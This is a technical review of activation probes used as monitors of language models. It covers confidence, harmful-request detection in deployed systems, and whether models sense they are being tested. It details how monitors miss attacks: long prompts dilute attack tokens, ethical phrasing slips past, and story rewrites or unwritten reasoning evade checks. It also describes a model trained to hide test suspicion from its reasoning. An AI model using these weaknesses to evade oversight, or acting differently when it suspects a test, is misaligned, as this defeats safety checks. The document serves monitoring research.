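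Some monitors, such as a system that decides when to consult a person, only have to identify the questions that the model tends to get wrong. A reading of difficulty is enough for this, but if the length of a proof predicts errors as well as a probe does, the developer doesn't need the activations. A monitor meant to catch a particular wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right needs the weaker signal, which differs between answers to the same question.

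### Asking the model

A numeric self-report is easier to obtain than a probe reading, but asking for one may change the state being measured. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this in *Don't Ask*, using eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They studied four affective states, including wellbeing and interest, but not confidence, so applying their results to confidence is an inference.

For each state, they built a probe from responses written under two opposite instructions, such as to act happy or to act sad. Each model then held 100 ten-turn conversations. At every turn, they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9 and read the probe twice, once over the response before the question and once at the start of the model's reply to it.

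The earlier probe reading was only weakly related to the ratings. Where the relationship was significant and positive, that reading explained on average 2.0% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for the reading taken after the question. The typical error in predicting a rating would still be 99% of the spread in the ratings with the earlier reading and 93% with the later one.

Asking the question also moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same point in the ordinary conversation. A question about the length of the previous response moved it just as far, so the interruption apparently caused the shift, not the subject of the question. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, which suggests that the models use these directions when they produce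 a number. But the rating was most closely related to its own state's probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and larger models did no better.

The R² of 0.39 for Gemma's stated confidence looks much stronger than these results, but it comes from an easier test. The Gemma researchers trained their probe to predict the stated number, so it could use anything in the activations that helped. Martorell and Bianchi fixed their probes in advance, from a separate definition of each state, which is a better test of whether a self-report measures the state it is named for.

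Self-reports of confidence can also fail by using too few values. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave five model variants multi-step arithmetic problems with an error planted in an earlier step. When asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave one of two values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both.

### Whether models know more than they say

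There is evidence, strongest for calibration, that a model's activations contain information about correctness that its stated confidence leaves out. Xi and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence on TriviaQA so that it, like the probe, was fitted to labelled answers. The probe still transferred better to other factual questions, so its advantage doesn't seem to come only from fitting. The probe also ranked answers better, with an AUC of 0.948 on TriviaQA against 0.825 for the stated confidence.

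They then fine-tuned a model from the same family on Qwen's reasoning, with each stated confidence replaced by the probe's score. On the three unfamiliar factual sets, the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and its AUC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Training on the same reasoning with the original numbers left the ECE at 0.522. A model can therefore learn to state much of what the probe reads, so the original problem was largely in how the model reported its confidence.

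In the forecasting study, removing one news article from a prompt noticeably changed the forecast's stated probability in 460 cases. In 107 of these, the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those cases. The probe picked up an influence that the reasoning omitted, but this result is easy to overread because the stated probability also reflected that influence.

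Detecting a problem is also different from predicting its consequences. Goel and colleagues' probes identified contexts with a planted error almost perfectly (AUC above 0.98) but were close to chance at predicting whether the error would lead to a wrong final answer. The probes may have relied partly on shallow cues, since the planted value itself differs from the correct one, though the researchers did compare versions of the same problem.

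Activations hold a better estimate of whether a model can answer a question than its stated confidence does. There is much weaker evidence that they reveal when a particular answer is wrong, and the evidence is weakest for errors the model makes consistently. Xi and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. On questions where Qwen consistently gave the same wrong answer, only 4% of its answers were right, yet the probe's average score was 0.67 and the average stated confidence was 0.89.

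Subhnil and colleagues found a related weakness on mathematics problems. They restarted each failed attempt from various points to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. The probe for their larger model rated 47% of failures as probably correct when the attempt had remained recoverable throughout, and 81% when a single step had made it unrecoverable. The probe was still well calibrated over all attempts, because failures were a minority and these errors did not show in the average. A second probe, trained differently on the same activations, tended to score the unrecoverable attempts lower than the recoverable ones, so the weakness comes at least partly from the probe and its training.

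## Estimated risk: probes for high-stakes and harmful requests

Unlike confidence, risk has no answer key, so somebody has to judge how serious each request is, and a probe learns that judge's opinion.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. They wanted to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's output could have serious consequences. Many of these conversations, such as requests for medical advice, are legitimate, so a high score is a reason to look more closely, not a sign of misuse.

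GPT-4o wrote roughly 8,000 training prompts in pairs. In one pair, a resident of a coastal town asks how to gather evidence against a chemical plant that is dumping waste, and an anxious teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. GPT-4o then rated the stakes of each prompt from 1 to 10 and gave its confidence in the rating. The researchers discarded every prompt rated 4 to 7 or with a confidence below 8, and labelled the rest "low" (1 to 3) or "high" (8 to 10).

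The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers tried six ways of combining scores from different tokens. The first three use the average score, the highest score and the last token's score, respectively. The fourth uses the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens. The softmax probe takes a weighted average that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens, and the attention probe learns a second direction that sets the weights.

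The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with AUCs above 0.99 on new synthetic prompts. The attention probe averaged 0.916 on six datasets from other sources, including medical reports, social-media posts about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Asking Llama-3.3-70B itself to classify the conversations worked better, though the paper gives its average AUC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%.

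The attention probe takes far less compute than a separate monitor model. Llama-3.3-70B has already computed the activations to answer the user, so the probe adds only about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as a monitor takes about 16 billion, a million times as many. As few as 32 examples from the traffic the probe will monitor raised its AUC noticeably, and with more examples it had a higher AUC than the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

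### Whether the score tracks degrees of risk

The probe's output, which runs from 0 to 1, is closer to a probability that GPT-4o would label the stakes high than to a measure of severity, because the training labels only distinguish high stakes from low. A request that is certainly of moderate seriousness and one that is equally likely to be trivial or grave could both score 0.5, although a reviewer would want to see the second one first.

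The training doesn't reward the probe for ranking a 10 above an 8, either. A probe that scored every 8 at 0.99 and every 10 at 0.97 would have a perfect AUC as long as it scored every low-stakes prompt lower. The researchers removed prompts rated 4 to 7 from the test data too, so the results don't show how the probe behaves in the middle of the scale.

A rough calculation suggests that it would do poorly there. The two groups' average ratings, about 2 and 9, are 7 points apart, and an AUC of 0.916 implies a d′ of 1.95. If the score rises in proportion to the rating, its typical error is 7/1.95, or about 3.6 points on a ten-point scale. The probe would then rank an input rated 7 above one rated 5 only 65% of the time.

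Human ratings are more consistent than that. McKenzie and colleagues rated 20 conversations from each dataset themselves, and two people's ratings of the same conversation differed by 1.69 points on average. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each person is typically about 1.5 points away from the consensus. Ratings may differ more on ordinary traffic, because GPT-4o had found these conversations easy to rate. Even so, ratings this consistent would be worth using as graded labels. GPT-4o has already rated the discarded prompts, so a researcher could train a probe on the full scale and test whether it orders the middle of the scale correctly.

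Other risk probes are also trained on yes-or-no labels. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trains a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm. The probes distinguish types of harm but not degrees. Each probe had only 10 harmful and 10 safe prompts, so if the researchers held out a tenth of them for testing, its accuracy depends on two prompts.

Some of the stakes probe's errors come from wording that has no bearing on the stakes. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Ethical language made the probe less likely to flag a prompt, so prompts advocating "responsible money laundering" could get past it. The probe still did far better on the six outside datasets than a classifier that used only word statistics.

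### How precise a deployed monitor has to be

A monitor's designer usually starts from two rates, the share of harmful requests it should catch and the share of harmless ones it may flag. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the d′ that achieves both is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share caught) + Φ⁻¹(1 − false-alarm rate).

To catch 90% of harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a probe's mean scores for harmful and harmless requests must be about 3.6 standard deviations apart (1.28 + 2.33), which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.995. By the same formula, a probe with an AUC of 0.916 should catch only 35% at that false-alarm rate, not far from the 43% that the best stakes probe achieved.

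Even a monitor with a d′ of 3.6 raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, then among a million requests the monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are true. The table shows what a monitor needs to raise that percentage while still catching 90% of harmful requests.

| False-alarm rate | d′ needed | AUC | Share of alarms that are true |
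|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 | 0.995 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 4.4 | 0.9990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 5.0 | 0.9998 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 5.5 | 0.99996 | 90% |

If harmful requests score an average of 50 points higher than harmless ones on a risk scale from 0 to 100, the first row allows a typical error of 14 points and the last row allows 9. Information is proportional to the square of d′, so the last row needs only about 2.4 times as much as the first. That sounds achievable if the bell curve holds even among the most extreme one in 100,000 harmless requests. But those requests probably belong to a separate group that resembles attacks, such as questions from security professionals, rather than being ordinary requests with unlucky scores.

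Kramár and colleagues tested their selected Gemini probe on short prompts written or checked by security experts. It caught 91% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests, which gives a d′ of 3.8. But it flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about security, so its d′ for separating attacks from those questions was 2.9.

They chose thresholds that minimise a weighted error, in which the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, this weighting makes a missed attack about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who disagrees with that ratio would need a different threshold for the same probe.

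Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester must run about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. The Gemini test set had 33,132 short harmless prompts but only 812 long ones. One probe flagged none of the 812, which is compatible with a true rate of 0.4%.

A small drift in a probe's scores can make a carefully chosen threshold unreliable. If a new kind of traffic raises every score by one standard deviation, the AUC stays the same but a false-alarm rate of 1% becomes 9%. Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUC when moved from a base model to versions with further training, even though the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. A developer therefore has to measure false alarms on the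 monitor's own traffic, and measure them again when that traffic changes.

### Pooling over tokens

Most probes score each token and then pool the scores. The simplest method is to average them, which reduces errors peculiar to single tokens, such as a jump at one alarming word, but not errors the tokens share. Tokens in the same prompt usually share a topic and style, and attention heads copy information between them, so their errors are probably correlated. If the correlation between any two tokens' errors is 0.2, averaging 10 tokens leaves 53% of a single token's error, and averaging 1,000 still leaves 45%.

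Averaging also weakens the signal if only a few tokens carry it. Putting a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary before a request for ways to harass people there can lower the stakes probe's score. The problem is much worse in long prompts. Kramár and colleagues built long attacks by inserting a harmful request into whole code repositories. Comparable harmless prompts had an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. In a 900,000-token prompt, a 50-token attack has 1/18,000 of the effect on a plain average that it would have on its own.

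Learned weights help less in long prompts. Suppose an attention probe gives each attack token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. Fifty attack tokens would get 99% of the total weight in a prompt of 500 tokens, but only 5% in a prompt of 900,000.

Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, but it gives a long harmless prompt more chances to score highly by accident. If token errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest error is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the average in a 100-token prompt and 4.9 in a 900,000-token prompt. A threshold that suits short prompts will therefore flag too many long harmless ones.

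A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average. With ten-token windows, that rise of 2.4 standard deviations shrinks to about 0.8, because independent errors partly cancel within each window. If the tokens in a window share half their error variance, the rise shrinks only to about 1.8. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected does this with learned weights inside each ten-token window.

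They trained all but one of the probes in this table on short prompts only, and set the thresholds on short prompts too.

| How the probe pools token scores | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average of a linear probe | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single token for each of several learned directions | 0.4% | 7.8% |
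| Highest ten-token window, attention-weighted | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The last row shows that attention-weighted averages can cope with long prompts if trained on them, perhaps by giving ordinary code even less weight. But training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the training hardware's memory. Changing the pooling gave most of the benefit without any long training data. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. It independently found designs that take the highest token score, and the final one missed 4.8% of long attacks.

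The best pooling method depends on where the evidence lies. Average conversation length ranged from 23 to 804 tokens across the stakes datasets, and the stakes often depended on the whole conversation. The plain average was among the best methods on these datasets, and the highest-scoring window was less reliable.

Even with better pooling, the selected Gemini probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the text and a detection prompt, missed 14% and 21%. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their results that probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's 2.04% and Pro's 2.21%. The probes' advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

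### Passing doubtful cases to a costlier check

A probe that is too inaccurate to make the final decision can still be useful as a screen. A probe with a d′ of 3.6 can catch 90% of harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 1%, or 99% at a false-alarm rate of 10% if the threshold is lowered. If flagged requests go to a second monitor instead of being blocked, the extra false alarms only use more computing time.

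In the earlier example with 100 harmful requests in a million, the screen passes on 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. About one in 1,000 of the requests it passes on is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 originally, which makes the second monitor's job easier. If the second monitor catches 90% of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, the system produces 89 true alarms and 100 false ones.

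That calculation assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. The harmless requests that reach the second monitor are the ones the first wrongly flagged, and the same alarming words may trigger both. If the second monitor flags 1% of them instead of 0.1%, false alarms rise to 1,000 and only 8% of alarms are true. A developer should therefore measure the second monitor's false-alarm rate on requests the first has flagged, because its rate on ordinary traffic will probably be lower.

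There is some evidence that probes and language models make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe's results by combining its scores with scores from some language models that performed worse than the probe on their own. They sent the language model the conversations closest to the probe's median score, then averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, sending 40% of conversations worked as well as running that model on all of them. Combining the probe with their strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, saved computation but did not improve on that monitor's best performance.

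Routing by the median makes sense only because half of McKenzie and colleagues' test conversations were high-stakes. In real traffic, almost all requests are harmless, so the median request is an ordinary one and the doubtful cases rank far above it. McKenzie and colleagues also advise against using their rule in deployment, because a real system would detect high-stakes conversations only to flag them for further processing.

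Kramár and colleagues instead search for the two thresholds between which the probe should defer to a language model. They rank the requests by probe score and start by sending all of them to the language model. They then assign requests to the probe from either end of the ranking, treating those at the bottom as harmless and those at the top as attacks. At each step, they choose the end that adds less error per call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is right where the language model is wrong. The resulting system had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the error bars overlap. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

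Anthropic's system has a similar structure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version screened every exchange with a small language model and passed about 10% to a larger one. The small model used about 77% of the total compute because it ran on every exchange. In the new version, a linear probe does the screening, and the second stage combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. This cut the system's compute by a factor of eight. During training, the probe's scores are averaged over a sliding window so that one token with an unusually high score doesn't get a whole exchange flagged.

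In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of those flags could be correct. Catching 90% of the harmful exchanges at that flag rate would require a d′ of about 4.6 for the whole system. The flag rate doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses. Cunningham and colleagues tested that separately by paying people to attack the system. In more than 1,700 hours, nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

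### Monitors that translate activations into text

A risk probe detects only the kinds of risk that its labels cover. Tools that translate a model's activations into text could also describe problems that nobody had thought to train a probe for. Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that such tools now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

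According to the same statement, Anthropic wants them because its researchers worry that monitors that read a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey points to Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

A written description is harder to use as a graded measurement than a probe's score. It has no threshold to adjust, so a person or a second model has to judge the risk from it, which adds errors. The description may also leave out much of what a monitor needs, as descriptions of single activations did in Denamganaï's experiments.

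Nobody has published a miss rate for the production monitors. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), a British government introduction to the subject, warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. A monitor with an unknown miss rate can still be useful alongside others, because it may catch something they miss. Using it as the only screen would be much riskier, since no second check would follow if it wrongly passed a request.

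## A model's view of oversight: probes for whether it thinks it is being tested

Researchers can check a confidence probe against whether the model's answers are correct, and a risk probe against reviewers' ratings. They have no comparable reference for how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. The monitor has to read the model's own estimate, even if that estimate is mistaken, and nobody knows what it is for any particular prompt.

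The usual labels record only where a prompt came from. Benchmark questions count as tests, and requests from chat logs count as ordinary use. But as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* points out, people in chat logs sometimes test a model with jailbreaks, and a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request. Asking the model whether it thought it was being tested doesn't reliably reveal what it thought, because the question changes the input and may create the suspicion.

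The labels are also only yes or no, so a probe's score can at best put prompts in the right order. Doubling the high scores and leaving the low ones alone would not change the AUC, so a score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much suspicion as a score of 2. Without a unit of suspicion, neither the slope f′ nor the linear Fisher information has a definite size. Researchers can still calculate a d′ between two groups of prompts, but it only measures how well the probe separates them. Even the order is uncertain, because yes-or-no labels don't rank obvious tests above subtle ones, just as they didn't rank the high-stakes prompts.

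### Choosing the best of 480 probes

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built 480 difference-of-means probes for Llama-3.3-70B, one for each of six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers. One dataset consists of questions about whether the model is being evaluated, and its probes contrast the activations at the answers "Yes" and "No".

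They tested every probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of questions about what models know of their own circumstances, and kept the probe from the best layer for each training dataset. They used the same prompts to select the six probes and to measure their reported AUCs, which ranged from 0.642 to 0.829.

Selecting this way inflates the result. With 200 prompts of each kind, the AUC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The best of 80 independent useless probes would typically reach 0.57, and the best of 480 would reach 0.59. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation from selection is smaller, and it can't explain an AUC of 0.8.

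A bigger problem is that the two kinds of prompt look different, since the tests are multiple-choice questions and the ordinary prompts are users' requests. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports that word counts alone separated them with an AUC of 0.993. The word "choices" indicated a test, and "write" indicated a request. Many directions in activation space respond to such differences, so a direction unrelated to testing may still separate the prompts well at some layer.

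Noël measured this effect on the probes in Manek's *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which used the same method and the same 400 test prompts. Noël randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, which makes the resulting direction meaningless, and then chose the best layer as usual. On four Qwen2.5 models, the AUCs of the meaningless directions were 70% to 116% as far from 0.5 as those of the published probes. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published AUC was 0.690, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.703 or 0.720, depending on the prompt format.

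Nguyen and colleagues compared one of their best probes (AUC 0.816) with random directions (AUC 0.517). But they tested the random directions only at the layer they had chosen for the real probe, the best of 80. Random directions also average an AUC of about 0.5 however well each one separates the prompts, because about half of them point the wrong way. Noël didn't repeat the stricter check on the 70-billion-parameter model, so that model's probe may contain more real signal than the Qwen probes.

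On other data, the probe classified 37% of the prompts in one set of deception tests as tests, and 100% in another. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the first set resembles real situations more closely. But their threshold also came from the 400 prompts, so these percentages may depend as much on how well the threshold transfers to other data as on whether the model represents the prompts as tests.

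### Whether the signal grows with model size

If larger models were better at noticing tests, safety tests would become less trustworthy as models grew. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded how far the best layer's AUC was from 0.5. This distance rose with model size, and they describe the trend as a power law that could forecast the behaviour of larger models.

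The trend is loose. Noël calculates a correlation of 0.60 between size and score, so size accounts for about 36% of the variation between models. Correcting for the choice of the best layer lowers the correlation to 0.56. But Chaudhary and colleagues had left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, because they suspected those models had seen benchmark data in training. They also found that changing the template that wraps a user's message substantially changed one model's score.

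When probes are judged by how far their AUC is from 0.5, a probe with an AUC of 0.3 rates as highly as one with 0.7, even though it tends to score ordinary prompts above tests. This is another problem for a monitor, because a developer would need labelled prompts to find out whether high scores indicate tests or ordinary prompts in each new model.

Manek tested more sizes within each family and found that the AUC did not rise steadily with model size. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen2.5, it went up and down. The best layer moved from late in the network to early as models grew, but Noël found that resampling the prompts typically moved the best layer across a quarter of the network, because many layers score almost equally well.

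Noël then showed that the score can rise or fall with model size within one experiment, depending on how the task is presented. The experiment paired each of six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation with each of six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, giving 36 contrasts. The text of the task was the same in all of them. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 contrasts and negative for 15. Correlations across four models are unstable, but noise from the test prompts doesn't fully explain these results, because each contrast gave a similar slope on separate halves of the prompts.

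The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions built from the same contrast but with different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different contrasts had an average cosine similarity of 0.375, which corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees. At that similarity, if activations varied equally in every direction, one probe's scores would account for only 14% of the variance in the other's.

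To find out how well such scores rank models, Noël calculated their reliability, which is the share of the variance that reflects stable differences between the models:

reliability = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_r/(kn)).

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, k is the number of wordings and n is the number of blocks of test prompts. The term σ²_mw measures how differently the wordings rank the models, σ²_mi measures how differently the test prompts rank them, and σ²_r is the remaining variance.

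With one wording and one block of prompts, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because the error from the wording is the same for every prompt and doesn't average away. Noise shared across neurons limits averaging in the same way. Unlimited wordings would raise the reliability to 0.54. These figures come from four models. The values differed in two other model families, but the reliability for one wording and one block was still no higher than 0.263. Noël estimates that a fair comparison of models needs at least nine wordings, even on generous assumptions.

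### A model that marks its suspicions

Evaluating a probe better requires a label for whether the model took each prompt for a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* creates one by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it takes a prompt for a test. The researchers first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that behave this way, then trained it not to mention testing or the symbol in its reasoning.

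Whether the model adds the symbol depends strongly on what it is told about being evaluated. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it added the symbol to 5% of answers by default, to 94% when the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation, and to none when the system prompt stated that it was not. Without such a statement, the model adds the symbol mostly when the prompt looks like an exam question. It did so on nearly all questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The symbol was slightly less common on prompts that led the original model to remark that the user seemed to be probing its behaviour.

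The researchers built ten probes on the original model, so that none could learn what § means, and used them to predict whether § would appear. They chose each probe's layer using separate data, which avoids the selection problem. The table shows the best probe at the point just before the model starts to reason, alongside a probe built from the 16 prompt pairs used in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*.

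| Prompts | AUC, best probe | Pairs the best probe misranks | AUC, probe from 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (users' conversations) | 0.794 | 21% | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 15% | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added signs of a test) | 0.512 | 49% | 0.494 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.527 | 47% | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 34% | 0.485 |

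At the median (d′ of about 0.59), the monitor ranks a prompt the model didn't mark above one it did about a third of the time. The four probes built from contrasting statements about the situation had medians from 0.45 to 0.56. The high scores on BBH mean little because its prompts began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

Even the score of 0.661 may not reflect any knowledge of testing. The researchers chose layers in the same way for 12 neutral directions, and the 95th percentile of those directions' scores was higher, at 0.692.

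Two other tools gave similar results. The Jacobian Lens, which estimates what words an activation is pushing the model towards, had a median AUC of 0.717. An Activation Oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations, had a median of 0.632. Both figures are for the best of many versions, which the researchers chose using the same four sets of prompts.

Failing to predict § doesn't quite amount to failing to read a suspicion, because training may have changed how the model represents tests, and the symbol doesn't cover every kind of suspicion. Such a change is hard to rule out, although *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that later training need not move the direction much. In the Olmo 3 models, the directions after three successive stages of training had cosine similarities of at least 0.998.

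### Whether the score tracks degrees of suspicion

That study also tested whether the 16-pair probe can rank prompts that are all tests. Its probes separated WildChat conversations from an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models. A language model then rated the responses to 1,000 of the benchmark's prompts from 0, if the response didn't mention being tested, to 3, if the tested model adapted its behaviour to the test. If the probe measured degrees of suspicion, its score should have risen with the rating, but the rank correlation between the two was below 0.19 in every model and at every layer.

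This correlation understates how well the probe ranks responses, because at least 94% of each model's responses were rated 0. If a fraction p of responses are rated above 0, even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would have a correlation of only about √(3p(1 − p)). For Qwen3-32B, p is 5.3%, so the limit is 0.39. The measured correlation of 0.188 is about half of that, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74.

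The comparison with random directions is more damaging, because they did better than the probe in four of the six models. Their best correlation for Qwen3-32B was 0.134, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.67. The ratings are also an imperfect standard, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

### Why the probes transfer badly

One possible explanation is that the suspicion is faint and ordinary variation between prompts hides it. The near-chance results on EvalAwareBench and Triggers fit this, as does the rarity of remarks about testing. But in the model trained to use §, the recognition was strong enough to determine what appeared in the answer. Pushing its activations along the 16-pair direction also raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and pushing them the other way lowered the rate on WildChat from 15% to 1%. Yet the same direction had predicted § on WildChat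 no better than chance. A direction can therefore affect the model's behaviour and still predict it poorly, as was also the case in the comparisons of probing and steering for truthfulness.

The second explanation is that models represent the suspicion of being tested differently in different contexts, so a probe built in one context misses it in another. Noël's directions support this, since only 27% of their variance was common to all the wordings. But each direction also contains the effect of the words that define the contrast, so these results can't show whether the representation of the suspicion itself changes.

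In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared six measures across as many as 37 models, including a probe's AUC and the models' ability to tell tests from ordinary use. Only one of the 15 correlations between measures was statistically significant, and they conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three separate things. Unreliable measures would produce the same pattern. If a probe score has a reliability of 0.018, its correlation with any other measure can't be expected to exceed √0.018, or about 0.13. The reliability may be higher across such a varied group of models, but researchers would have to measure it before treating a weak correlation as evidence of separate abilities.

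Their steering experiment, however, suggests that at least part of the representation is shared between contexts. Adding one direction to three layers of Llama-3.1-8B changed its performance on three different tasks, while random directions had no such effect.

The third explanation, that the probes learned what tests look like, has the most direct support. Suppose recognising a test moves the activations by t, and the layout of a benchmark question moves them by q. If all the tests have that layout and none of the ordinary prompts do, a difference-of-means probe points along t + q. When q is much larger than t, the probe mainly detects layout. If the training data instead contains equal numbers of all four combinations of purpose and layout, q cancels and the probe points along t.

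Devbunova (2026) made this comparison in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, using two logistic probes on Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained on benchmark questions and casual requests. The other was also trained on casual text used as examples of tests and on users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Usual training | Purpose and layout varied separately |
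|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual text standing for tests | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The second column shows that the usual probe responded almost entirely to layout. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

The third column is weaker evidence that the new probe detects suspicion. The casual "tests" were opening lines from MuTual, a collection of dialogues for testing reasoning, and there is no sign that the model took them for tests. Both kinds of ordinary prompt came from one collection of users' requests, so the probe could have learned to recognise that collection. Neither probe classified any prompt from two safety benchmarks as a test, although other models sometimes remark on being tested when they see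 such prompts.

A result from Nayan and colleagues seems to contradict this explanation. They rewrote prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset in ways that disrupted the models' answers about whether they were being tested. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. Probes trained on the original prompts still separated the two kinds of rewritten prompt with AUCs of at least 0.98, so they didn't depend on exact phrasing. But a paraphrase usually keeps a question's subject and often its answer options. Those differ between the two kinds of prompt in this dataset, so the probes may have relied on them.

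Surface form therefore explains much of the probes' high scores on familiar benchmarks, and dependence on context probably contributes to their failures elsewhere. There is less reason to think that the model's suspicion of being tested is always faint. More data or a better estimate of the noise would help detect a faint signal, but if a probe is detecting layout, more data of the same kind would only make it detect layout more precisely.

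### Asking the model about a transcript

Developers can also show a model a finished conversation and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) does this with up to five questions per conversation, chosen separately for each model. The score is the fraction of questions that the model answers with "evaluation". Across 12 models, the AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, so the models misranked 11% to 24% of pairs of one test and one non-test conversation.

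These results are better than the probes' 34%, but the tasks are different. Li and colleagues labelled each conversation by its source, whereas the probes had to predict what another model would recognise. Manek tried both methods on the same prompts, and the probes usually did better. Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 47.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing, while its best probe had an AUC of 0.792. Small models may be bad at answering the question, and the probe's score came from the best layer, which favours the probe. Gemma 2 2B did better when asked, answering correctly 77% of the time.

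The fraction ranges from 0 to 1, but with five questions it can take only six values. A middle score also doesn't necessarily mean moderate suspicion. On realistic work tasks from one benchmark, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motive for the conversation, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked about the conversation's origin. Averaging the two gives a score near 0.5, even though neither answer indicates doubt.

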